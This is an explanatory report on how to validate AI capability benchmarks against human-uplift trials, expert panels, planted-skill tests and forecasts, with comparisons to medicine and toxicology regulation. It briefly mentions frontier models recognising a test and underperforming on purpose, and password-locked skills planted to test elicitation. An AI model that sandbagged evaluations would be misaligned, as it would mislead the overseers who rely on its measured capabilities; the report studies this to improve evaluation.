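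Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group, which had no AI. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would still occur by chance about one time in four. After the second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the internet group, but its description of the two attempts adds up to two. A figure caption reproduced in *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the study, puts the AI group one person ahead at the end, which fits a total of three.

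Staff helped people who got stuck, which probably made the two groups' results more alike. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their procedure was too easy to reveal a difference, and that hardly anyone should be able to complete a good test without AI. Active Site had the opposite problem, because its core tasks were so hard that hardly anyone completed them even with AI. One remedy they suggest is to divide a procedure into segments and let people attempt each segment even if they failed the previous one. This would also help benchmark developers learn which parts of the work a score predicts.

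The pilot was most useful for showing how AI help goes wrong in practice. During preparation, a version of ChatGPT that could take video and audio repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to fix this, but people complained that its long replies slowed them down. A written question about a failed experiment would not reveal either problem.

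Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that studies of this kind should abandon statistical significance and concentrate on detailed observation, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. That approach is reasonable for learning how AI helps, but it is unsuitable for validating a substitute benchmark, since the developer needs an estimate of the effect and its uncertainty to compare with the benchmark score.

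### Members of the public with medical symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial of medical advice that allows a closer comparison, because it has results for the same models on exam questions, on patient scenarios without human participants, and in conversation with people. Raman and colleagues later reanalysed the trial's data.

According to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, an article on a German technology news site, language models had achieved near-perfect results in tests of medical knowledge. On the trial's ten scenarios, the three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone, but correctly chose what the patient should do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor, in only 56.3%.

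The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors had written the scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed in the brain, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). Each participant used one of the three models or, in the control group, any other source they chose, such as an internet search.

People using a model identified a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, compared with 47% for the control group. They chose the right course of action in at most 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. On their own, the models scored at least 60 percentage points higher than the people using them at recognising conditions, but only about 12 points higher at choosing what to do next. A single figure for the gap between a benchmark and human results can therefore mislead, even within one trial.

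The researchers also compared the models' scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, with the results of people using the models. The exam scores were higher in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some models scored above 80% on questions where people using them succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The conversations help explain this. The models named at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of them, but people often failed to pick it out. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that people didn't know which details the model needed, and that small changes in wording produced very different answers. Reuters describes two people with the same scenario, a bleed in the brain. One described the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told that person to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the model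 advised lying down in a dark room.

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that describing the models as performing much better alone was somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written the prompts for those tests. The reanalysis by Raman and colleagues partly supports her, since about a fifth of the total fall came from having patients instead of doctors write the description.

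The trial is itself a proxy for use by people who are ill, because its participants were acting out scenarios. A person who is actually ill may notice symptoms that the scenario leaves out, or may be too frightened to describe their symptoms well. According to Reuters, the researchers plan a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time. Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat with newer models yet.

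A benchmark that overstates how much a model helps people leads to needless trials or safeguards in biosecurity, but in medicine it may lead a company to release a product that leaves patients no better off, or worse off, than if they had searched the internet.

### Doctors and medical students

People with medical training have benefited much more from language models, at least on prepared cases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time and those without one 32.4%. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

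Qualified doctors start from a higher level, so they have less room to improve. The 46 doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) answered 70.8% of questions correctly unaided and 82.6% with a model. They switched to the correct answer in 64.3% of cases where only the model was right and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where only the doctor was right, so they were not simply copying the model.

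A model's score on its own doesn't necessarily predict how well doctors will do with its help. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a third trial, published in 2026, doctors diagnosed better with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors using AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in either of the later trials.

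A doctor's training thus closes less of the gap than one might hope, but it does seem to prevent the worst failures. Doctors and students can describe a case in medical terms and can often recognise a plausible answer in a list. Members of the public in the British trial struggled with both. The prepared cases also help, because someone has already selected the facts that matter.

### Simulated customers and real ones

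Outside medicine, Hong and colleagues mention trials of AI in education, software development and political persuasion that also produced results benchmarks would not have suggested. For software agents that serve customers, researchers have tested the substitution made in the benchmark τ-bench, where a second language model plays the customer instead of the real people used in the target evaluation. This is much cheaper than hiring people.

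*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The simulated customers were more alike and more cooperative than people. They gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went badly. When the models rated the agent's service, they often gave higher marks than people did.

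*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The agent scored higher with simulated customers than with people on moderately difficult tasks, and lower on hard ones. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out, so an average score that matches the human result doesn't prove that the simulation is accurate. The simulated customers were also worse stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other people, so a company could validate the benchmark on one group of customers and get wrong results for another.

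The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues found that changing this model shifted the rate by up to 9 percentage points. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and tried seven models as the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. With a pass mark of 75%, the agent would have passed with three of the seven simulated customers.

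Jain and Sandhu had no human customers, so they couldn't tell which score was most accurate. Instead, they checked whether each simulated customer followed its instructions. In 24.4% of successful conversations, the customer broke its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. One customer, for example, began by giving its name and telephone number. These lapses hardly changed the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations that contained them, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average because it had less to find out. The benchmark can therefore give a plausible score to a conversation that leaves out part of the agent's job.

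### What causes the gaps

The studies point to four causes of the gaps between benchmark results and those of the evaluations they replace: steps the benchmark leaves out, how people use the model, the scoring rules and the age of the models. The remedies differ, so it helps to know which cause is responsible for a particular gap.

Missing steps are the easiest to overlook, since a benchmark looks complete to someone who already knows the subject. An exam question describes the patient's illness in full, whereas a real patient has to work out what to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". It cites a 1975 study in which doctors read each new patient's referral letter and took a history. Their diagnosis at that point matched the one finally accepted in 66 of 80 cases, so most of the diagnosing was done by the stage at which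 a typical exam question starts.

A benchmark can include some of that work. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* proposes recording whether a model asks the key questions first and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plans. No written test can include handling samples or finding the right switch on a machine. *Press the Red Button, Dave* suggests a compromise in which researchers run a few rigorous laboratory studies and then build cheaper benchmarks around the difficulties people had in them.

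How people use a model is harder to simulate, and harder to improve than it first appears. In the trial with 46 doctors, when the model supported its advice with a citation, doctors who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But doctors who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Whether citations help overall therefore depends on how often the model is wrong, and a developer could not have learned this from the model's answers alone.

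The relative importance of missing steps and human use seems to differ between fields. In the British medical trial, about half of the lost accuracy arose after the model had replied, when people had to decide what to believe. In laboratory work, the missing hands-on steps probably matter more, because AI helped novices a great deal in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which involved no bench work. This comparison is tentative because nobody has run both tests on the same people.

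Scoring rules can create or hide a gap between a benchmark and the evaluation it replaces. Active Site's main measure counted participants as failures unless they completed all three core tasks, and on that measure the AI group did slightly worse. Counting steps instead put the AI group ahead almost everywhere. On τ-bench, the automatic score records only success or failure, so it misses much of the difference between a good conversation and a bad one. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on a long virology task, they scored refusals as zero, which makes a model look less capable than it is. Researchers can check for this cause cheaply by rescoring the existing answers and samples under a different rule. If the gap mostly disappears, they don't need another trial to explain it.

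GPT-4o was no longer current when the British trial came out, but its age does not explain why it did well when tested alone and badly when the public used it, since both results came from the same model. Age does matter when someone compares a new model's benchmark score with the result of an old trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, partly because newer biology systems make fewer errors and people are getting better at using AI.

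Nobody knows how quickly the laboratory results will change. After seeing the trial result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. The middle half of their predictions for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, which is a narrow range given that their previous median forecast had been five times too high. A developer that cites the 2025 trial to dismiss a high score from a 2026 model is also forecasting how newer models would affect the laboratory results, usually without giving a number.

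## Validating a benchmark when no trusted reference exists

The laboratory and medical comparisons all treated the trial's result as the right answer. For the most serious risks, developers have no measurement they can trust that much. Nobody has records of novices who caused an outbreak with an AI system's help, so there are no outcomes to compare with benchmark scores, and asking volunteers to make a dangerous virus would be unethical. Experts also disagree about the size of the risk. When Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters how likely people were to cause a major outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

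Medicine has long had a similar problem. Walter and Irwig report that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard, meaning a reference treated as free of error. They warn against assuming instead that one observer, such as a senior clinician, is always right, because this biases the estimated error rates of the other observers.

### The limits of a trial as a reference

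A well-run trial can partly make up for the missing outcomes, but it is an imperfect reference. METR points out that the virology trial directly covered only one threat model (an account of who might cause harm and how), that of a novice working in a laboratory. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts design a new weapon would be much harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

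A trial's result also mixes the model's ability with the participants' skill at using it. The 40% of participants who never uploaded an image may have missed useful help working out why an experiment failed, although METR says more data is needed to tell. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 7% to 20% for people who show it photographs and doesn't help the rest. If 40% of participants never upload one, the measured benefit falls from 13 percentage points to about 8, and researchers need more than twice as many participants to detect it.

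Skill at using AI also changes over time. One researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected that someone new to generative AI would gain little from it at first but might succeed after six months of learning. Another complained that people confuse users' current ability to do a task with AI and the ability they might have a few years after a model's release. Release decisions usually depend on future skill as well as the present skill that a trial measures.

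These problems make a trial more likely to miss a dangerous model than to wrongly flag a harmless one. Chance has a similar effect. Researchers often plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even without these problems, such a trial would miss a fifth of the models with an effect of that size. The virology trial had a much lower than 80% chance of detecting a moderate benefit, because so few people succeeded.

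### What an imperfect reference does to the numbers

Errors in the reference distort the apparent accuracy of any benchmark checked against it. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 dangerous models and 1,000 harmless ones, which is far more than anyone could put through a trial but keeps the arithmetic simple. The benchmark has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so it flags 900 of the dangerous models and clears 900 of the harmless ones. The reference is a trial with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 800 dangerous models and 50 harmless ones.

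If the benchmark and the trial make their errors independently, the benchmark flags 720 of those 800 dangerous models and 5 of the 50 harmless ones. A developer who trusts the trial would therefore calculate the benchmark's sensitivity as 725 out of 850, or 85.3%. The benchmark clears 875 of the 1,150 models that the trial clears, so its apparent specificity is 76.1%. Most of its apparent false alarms are dangerous models that the trial missed.

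Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive the general formula. Let *d* be the share of models that are dangerous, *s* and *f* the benchmark's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and *S* and *F* the same rates for the reference. The benchmark's apparent sensitivity is then:

(*d* × *s* × *S* + (1 − *d*) × *f* × *F*) / (*d* × *S* + (1 − *d*) × *F*)

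If the errors are independent, any benchmark that is better than chance can look worse than it is, but never better. The understatement can be severe when dangerous models are rare. If 5% of the models are dangerous, the same benchmark appears to catch only 47% of them, because more than half of the models the trial flags are harmless.

The benchmark can also look better than it is if it and the trial tend to miss the same dangerous models. For example, a model that helps people mainly by interpreting photographs could score low on both a written benchmark and a trial whose participants never upload photographs. In the extreme case, the trial misses every dangerous model that the benchmark misses. The table compares the two cases with the truth.

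| | Truth | Independent errors | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 85.3% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | 90% | 76.1% | 83.0% |
| Dangerous models among those the benchmark clears | 10% | 12.5% | 4.5% |

The last row matters most for rule-out use. With shared misses, the developer believes that 45 of the 1,000 cleared models are dangerous. All 45 are harmless models that the trial wrongly flagged, and the 100 dangerous models that the benchmark cleared all count as correct clearances. A developer who doesn't know how far the errors overlap can't tell whether the measured sensitivity is too high or too low.

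Developers can partly make up for the lack of a trusted reference by running the benchmark on models that are almost certainly harmless, such as small models from several years ago. They can count every flag as a false alarm without running a trial. But these old models are easy to identify as harmless, so the benchmark may raise more false alarms on harmless models that are nearly capable enough to be dangerous.

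Another option is to combine two references. If two independent trials each had the error rates above, and the developer counted a model as dangerous only when both flagged it, the benchmark's apparent sensitivity would be 89.7%, almost exactly its true value. The apparent specificity would fall to 69%, because many dangerous models would now count as harmless. This may be a good trade-off for rule-out use, although the models that both trials flag may be the most obviously dangerous ones, which any benchmark would catch. Toxicologists have likewise checked tests for skin sensitisation (the tendency to cause skin allergies) against both animal and human results.

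### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

Latent class analysis estimates the error rates of both tests at once. It treats the truth as a hidden category and infers the rates from how often the tests agree and disagree. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed when two tests provide enough information for this.

If researchers give two tests to one group of people, there are four possible combinations of results. Their frequencies add up to 100%, so any three determine the fourth. But there are five unknowns: the false-positive and false-negative rates of each test, and the share of people who have the disease. A second group with a different share of sick people adds three frequencies and only one unknown. That gives six frequencies and six unknowns, which is usually enough to solve for all the unknowns.

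Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates agree well with these rates, but the patients came from the same sanatorium study, so the check was probably not fully independent.

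The method assumes that the share of dangerous cases differs between the groups, that each test has the same error rates in both groups, and that the tests make their errors independently. It also produces two solutions, one of which swaps sick and healthy people. Researchers have to reject one using prior knowledge, such as knowing that the older test is better than guessing.

For AI models, a developer could use small models as one group and frontier models as the other. The error rates might well differ between the groups, since a frontier model is more likely to recognise a test and underperform on purpose. Independence is also doubtful, because a written benchmark and a trial in which people type questions to a chatbot have much in common. Hui and Walter thought independence a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

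A violation of the independence assumption can go unnoticed. Suppose the benchmark misses 10 of every 100 dangerous models and the trial misses 20. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 2. Suppose both miss the same 6 instead, and every other assumption holds. Even with unlimited data, the method would put the benchmark's miss rate at 4.7% rather than 10%, and the trial's at 15% rather than 20%. The six estimates would reproduce the six observed frequencies exactly, so the developer could not detect the problem from the data.

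Statisticians can add a term for the dependence between tests, but the data may then be insufficient to estimate the model. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) explains that the extra unknowns leave no unique solution and presents an iterative procedure to get round this. Subtil and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with different assumptions about dependence fitted the same data equally well but gave different accuracy estimates. Analysts therefore have to choose between models using knowledge of how the tests work, and *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* advises them to do so in advance if they can.

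Some evidence suggests that the approach works for software. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied Hui and Walter's method to two machine-learning classifiers and compared the estimated error rates with the true ones. Three of the four estimates were within about 0.03 of the true rate, but the fourth was 0.31 when the true rate was 0.21. An error of that size would matter to a developer who has promised that at most 2% of cleared models are dangerous.

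The bigger obstacle is the shortage of data. Hui and Walter had results for 1,877 people, but only a handful of AI models have been through both a biology benchmark and a laboratory trial. Latent class methods are therefore more useful for checking graders, who may produce thousands of judgements on a single benchmark.

### When the graders make the same mistakes

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimate the error rates of several observers from patient records whose true entries nobody knows. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true entries, such as the majority view. It estimates each observer's error rates as if the guess were right, then revises the guess by giving more weight to the observers who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing. Evaluators can use the same procedure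 on a panel of language models that grade a benchmark's answers.

The standard form of the method assumes that observers make errors independently, but language models don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

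The multiplier that corrects for related questions in a benchmark also works for judges with related errors. It reduces the nine models to the equivalent of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy, but these recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

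Choosing better models for the panel doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the same calculation, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open-weight models made a panel's errors more independent, but on one of the two datasets the larger panel was slightly less accurate than the three strong models alone.

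Shared errors can change an evaluation's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that counted every vote separately with one that counted each pair of answers once. In up to 28% of their comparisons, only the first test found a statistically significant difference between two systems. They recommend checking the judges on a small set of trusted examples to find their shared mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) tries to model the dependence between judges directly, which again requires assumptions about its form.

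### Scores that should agree and scores that should not

Psychologists can't observe a trait such as openness to experience, so they check whether their tests of it behave as their theory of the trait predicts. Different tests of the same trait should give similar results (convergent validity), and those results should agree less closely with tests of other traits (discriminant validity). In Kearns's example, if a mathematics benchmark correlates no better with another mathematics benchmark than with a history quiz, there is no reason to think it measures mathematical skill in particular.

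In biology, for example, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting should agree closely with virologists' ratings of a model's advice to novices, and less closely with a benchmark of tax law. This check assumes that someone can say in advance which tests should agree. Kearns's data on 19 reasoning tasks shows why discriminant evidence, meaning weak agreement between tests of different abilities, is hard to obtain. All the correlations between tasks were positive, and one factor that partly tracked model size accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. The correlations still varied widely, with 0.93 for two tasks about looking up attributes in lists and as little as 0.11 for two very different tasks.

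Kearns proposes a statistical model that accounts for the size of AI models before extracting capabilities. Three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, although they still correlated with size. The statistical model also predicted results on held-out tasks slightly better on average than an established method did, with a smaller error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

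Even a perfect pattern of correlations has limited value for rule-out use. Two written virology tests can agree with each other and differ from every other test even though neither involves handling samples. Their agreement shows that they measure the same ability, which may not be the one an attacker needs. Kearns adds that AI models, unlike the people psychologists study, are not a stable population, because companies may release only the models that test well and new models quickly replace old ones. A developer would have to repeat the analysis for each generation of models.

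### Models with a planted capability

Developers can also train a skill into some copies of a model, leave it out of others, and check whether the benchmark scores separate the two groups. Because they know which copies were trained to have the skill, they can measure the benchmark's sensitivity and specificity without an outside reference.

To keep the test safe, evaluators can choose a harmless skill that no model could have picked up elsewhere, such as an invented laboratory procedure with its own rules. One team trains copies of a model so that some learn the procedure, some don't, and some learn it but show it only when the prompt contains a password. A second team, which doesn't know which copy is which, runs the benchmark and decides whether each copy has the skill. The password-protected copies test elicitation, because a low score for one of them means the testers failed to bring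 out a skill it has.

Copies are cheap compared with trials, but the developer still needs many of them. If a benchmark flags all 30 copies that have the skill, the developer can be 95% confident only that it would catch at least 90% of such copies. Showing a sensitivity of at least 95% with the same confidence takes 59 correct results in a row. Both figures assume independent results, but copies of the same model with similar training will tend to pass or fail together, so it is better to use several models and training methods.

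The method assumes that a planted skill behaves like one acquired in ordinary training. That assumption fails if the developer trains the copies on questions like the benchmark's, because the copies may learn to answer such questions without being able to help anyone. Training them on manuals and laboratory records makes the test fairer.

Removing a skill is harder to verify than adding one. Training a copy of a model to forget virology may only suppress the skill. Developers can check by briefly retraining the copy. If a few dozen examples bring the skill back, the copy probably never lost it, and the benchmark failed to detect it.

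Planting skills in a model can validate how a benchmark elicits and grades answers, but it can't show that the questions cover what an attacker would need or that a person could use the model's answers. Participants in the virology trial could have failed even if the benchmark had perfectly measured the skill of the model they used.

### Harmless stand-in tasks

In a trial with people, a harmless task that requires similar skills can replace the dangerous one. In the virology trial, the harmless task was producing adeno-associated virus. Most of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that success on the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to construct an influenza virus. This is informed opinion, and no one has measured the correlation.

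A cybersecurity researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had a similar worry that the measured uplift may not matter if the practice environment isn't realistic enough. Another interviewee suggested asking specialists and decision-makers before a study starts how good a stand-in they consider the task to be. If they answer only after seeing the result, they can dismiss the task as unrealistic or overlook its faults depending on whether they like the result.

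The central assumption is that AI helps about as much with the stand-in as it would with the dangerous task. But gene therapists routinely use adeno-associated virus, so models have probably seen plenty of practical advice about it. They may know much less about a rarely studied pathogen, in which case the trial would overstate the danger. The trial could also understate the danger if the dangerous task includes a planning problem that suits AI especially well and that the stand-in leaves out.

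Researchers could test part of this assumption on several harmless tasks, some with many published instructions and some with few. If AI helps much less with the poorly documented tasks, a result from a well-documented one probably overstates how much AI would help with an obscure pathogen. If it helps equally with all of them, the substitution is easier to defend. Either way, the researchers would still be extrapolating from harmless tasks to a dangerous one.

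### Expert panels

Experts can judge things that no trial can safely test, such as whether a model's plan would work. The usual method is to have several experts rate each answer, treat the majority rating as correct, and compare the automated grader's ratings with it. This assumes that every answer has one correct rating and that the experts' mistakes cancel out.

Some answers don't have one correct rating. Virologists may disagree about whether advice would help a novice, either because "help" is vague or because the answer depends on the novice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that in such cases, the usual approach to selecting graders can select ones that perform as much as 34% worse than those selected by alternative methods.

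A benchmark might contain 100 answers, 80 with a clear rating and 20 on which experts split six to four. Grader A makes four mistakes on the clear answers and sides with the majority on all of the disputed ones, so it scores 96%. Grader B makes no mistakes on the clear answers and sides with the majority on half of the disputed ones, so it scores 90%. A developer who forces every answer to have one correct rating will choose A, even though only A made definite mistakes. It is better to let experts mark more than one rating as acceptable and to report results for clear and disputed answers separately.

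When a benchmark is used to rule out danger, the majority rule gives too little weight to disputed answers. If four virologists in ten think that a model's advice would work, a developer shouldn't record the model as having failed. One option is to count an answer as dangerous when a stated minority of the panel, perhaps a quarter, thinks it is. This will cause more false alarms, but a false alarm is less harmful here than missing a dangerous answer.

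Experts can also make the same error. The virologists in the forecasting survey greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, and surveying more virologists with the same training might well have repeated the mistake while making the estimate look more certain. Panel members' errors would probably be less similar if the panel included people who teach beginners in the laboratory.

### Forecasts registered before the result

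A trial measures how many novices complete a set of tasks, but a regulator wants to know how much the risk of an outbreak has risen. No dataset connects the two, so people have to judge what the trial result implies about the risk. They can at least state in advance what they would conclude from each possible result.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to do this for an imagined repeat of the virology trial with newer models. The median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% in a scenario with a 50% success rate. Estimated risk therefore rose roughly fourfold when the success rate rose tenfold.

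For an outbreak that would kill 100,000 people, a rise in probability from 0.3% to 0.7% adds 400 expected deaths, which a regulator can weigh against the cost of stricter safeguards. Conditional forecasts also let a developer and a regulator agree beforehand that, for example, a success rate of 25% would trigger those safeguards, which makes it harder for either to reinterpret an unwelcome result.

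The method assumes that the forecasters' judgement is sound, which nobody can check for the outbreak itself. The probability of a year without an outbreak is 99.7% if the true risk in 2028 is 0.3%, and 99.3% if it is 0.7%. Seeing no outbreak that year would therefore barely help us judge which forecast was better.

Researchers can check how well the same people predicted the trial's result. The 15 who predicted it most accurately gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% before they learned the result and 0.10% afterwards, compared with 0.3% and 0.2% for everyone who answered both surveys. However, 15 people is a small group, and skill at predicting a trial may not carry over to predicting rare disasters.

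The disagreement between forecasters was also much larger than the effect of the trial's result. A success rate of 25% roughly doubled the median estimate, while the middle half of the original estimates spanned a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's result, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

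### The circularity objection

A sceptic can object that this validation is circular. A developer checks a benchmark against a trial, defends the trial with expert opinion, and checks the experts against other experts or the benchmark. If none of these is trustworthy to begin with, agreement between them shouldn't make any of them more trustworthy.

Some validation procedures are circular. In discrepant analysis, researchers compare a new test with an imperfect reference and use a third test only when the two disagree. When they agree, the researchers assume that both are right, so the new test helps determine the answers it is scored against. Suppose the new test is a coin toss, half the models are dangerous, and the reference and the third test both have the error rates of the trial in the earlier example. The coin would appear to catch 62% of the dangerous models, when it actually catches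 50%. Subtil and colleagues report that the FDA considers the method inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity, though they find that it can come closer to the truth than the alternatives in some conditions. A developer would introduce the same circularity by repeating a laboratory trial only when its result contradicted the benchmark.

Agreement between methods is informative when they could easily have disagreed. If two strangers separately describe the same unusual car, each becomes more believable, even if we knew nothing about their reliability before. If they talked first, their agreement is much weaker evidence. Similarly, a planted-skill test, a trial with harmless tasks and a panel of experts rely on different assumptions, so a single mistake is unlikely to distort the results of all three. A developer can strengthen this evidence by stating beforehand which results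 would count against the benchmark.

It also helps to have an independent check. Hossain and colleagues' set of trusted examples provides one for automated graders. In biology, a qualified scientist can test some of a model's advice directly, for instance by ordering a harmless DNA sequence that the model suggested and seeing whether the cloning works. The result doesn't depend on the benchmark, a novice's skill or a vote.

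This reply is convincing for the claim that a model gives correct laboratory advice, and fairly convincing for the claim that novices can use that advice on harmless tasks. It is weak for the claim that a low score means a low risk of an outbreak, because the developer has only forecasts that nobody can check. The developer can still use the benchmark, but should claim only that it predicts results on the stand-in tasks. The developer should present the step from those tasks to real harm as a separate judgement, naming the people who made it and giving the range of their estimates.

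## How regulators accept substitute tests in toxicology, medicine and automated driving

Regulators in other fields often have to decide whether a cheaper test can replace one that is slow, expensive or dangerous. Toxicologists test chemicals on cells instead of animals. Drug regulators sometimes accept a scan or a blood test as evidence that a drug works, and vehicle authorities let manufacturers simulate hazardous traffic. The reference measurements in these fields are rarely perfect either. AI regulators could borrow much, but not all, of what these fields do.

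### From a new chemical test to an official guideline

The OECD's 2005 guidance document on validation sets out the procedure for chemical tests. The developer first writes down what the test measures, which regulatory decision it supports, how to turn a result into a verdict, and which chemicals it cannot assess. In toxicology, a test's applicability domain is the range of chemicals and responses for which it works.

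The next stage is prevalidation, in which the developer refines the protocol and at least one independent laboratory tries it. Some tests perform worse outside the developer's laboratory, and it is better to find that out before paying for a larger study. If the results are poor, the developer improves the test or abandons it.

In the main study, several laboratories, often three or four, test the same chemicals. The organisers normally label the samples with code numbers so that staff don't know which ones should test as harmful. Because some may be dangerous, each laboratory can keep safety information in sealed envelopes, to open only in an emergency. If it opens one, it must explain why in writing. The organisers decide beforehand how much disagreement between laboratories they will accept. They can also begin with a few chemicals and drop any laboratory that doesn't follow the protocol,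 as long as they record which data they left out and why.

The chemicals should range from strongly harmful to harmless, and the organisers need reliable reference results for all of them. Human data would be best, but they come mostly from accidents, workplaces and a few volunteer studies. People rarely document exposures that did no harm, so organisers can seldom use human data to measure how many false alarms a test raises. They therefore often use animal results as the reference by default.

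A panel of scientists who took no part in the study and have nothing to gain from the outcome then reviews the evidence. The panel sees all the results, including those from unsuccessful experiments. Its members don't have to agree, but their report should explain any dissent. Each regulator then decides for itself whether to accept the test.

If the OECD's member countries adopt the test, experts turn the protocol into a test guideline, separating the steps that every laboratory must follow from those they leave to professional judgement. When the experts can't agree whether a detail matters, the OECD recommends an experiment to find out. Under the Mutual Acceptance of Data system, a company that follows a guideline in one member country can normally use the results in the others.

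The OECD acknowledges that its test guidelines rest largely on older methods that regulators accepted through long use, without formal validation by today's criteria. A new test may therefore have to meet a standard that the test it replaces never met. The same could happen in AI if regulators demanded strong evidence for benchmarks while accepting red-teaming because it is familiar.

### Fitting the evidence to the use

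ICCVAM, a committee of 17 US agencies, reviewed this approach in *Validation, Qualification, and Regulatory Acceptance of New Approach Methodologies* (2024). It endorsed the OECD's principles but found that the process had often been long and expensive. In a presentation to US government advisers, Zuang (2023) similarly described the principles as universal but the process as out of date.

ICCVAM recommends matching the evidence for a test to how the test will be used. A test that catches nearly all harmful chemicals but raises many false alarms may be good enough for choosing which of 1,000 chemicals to study further, though it would be little help in deciding what dose of a single chemical is safe. Developers are most likely to succeed if they start with a narrow use and add others as data accumulate. Some methods, such as large robotic screens and machine-learning models, may not need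 a comparison between laboratories.

ICCVAM also prefers tests whose developers can explain why they work. If the only evidence for a test is that its results correlated with harm in past data, regulators may have to limit it to chemicals very similar to those in the data. A known biological mechanism gives regulators some reason to trust the test on a new class of chemicals.

Companies can build regulators' confidence in a new method by submitting its results alongside those from the old one for a while. Regulators can then see how often the two methods would have led to different decisions, without yet relying on the new one.

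There is also a shortcut for tests that closely resemble an accepted one. The OECD publishes performance standards, which consist of the essential features of the accepted test, a minimum list of reference chemicals, and the accuracy and reliability that a similar test must achieve on them. The developer can add chemicals to the list, but not ones used to design the test. Performance standards also help with patented methods. The OECD doesn't issue guidelines that depend on one company's unique equipment, partly to avoid giving that company a monopoly, but it can describe the method in general terms and let competitors show that their versions perform as well.

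### Replacing a mouse test for skin allergies

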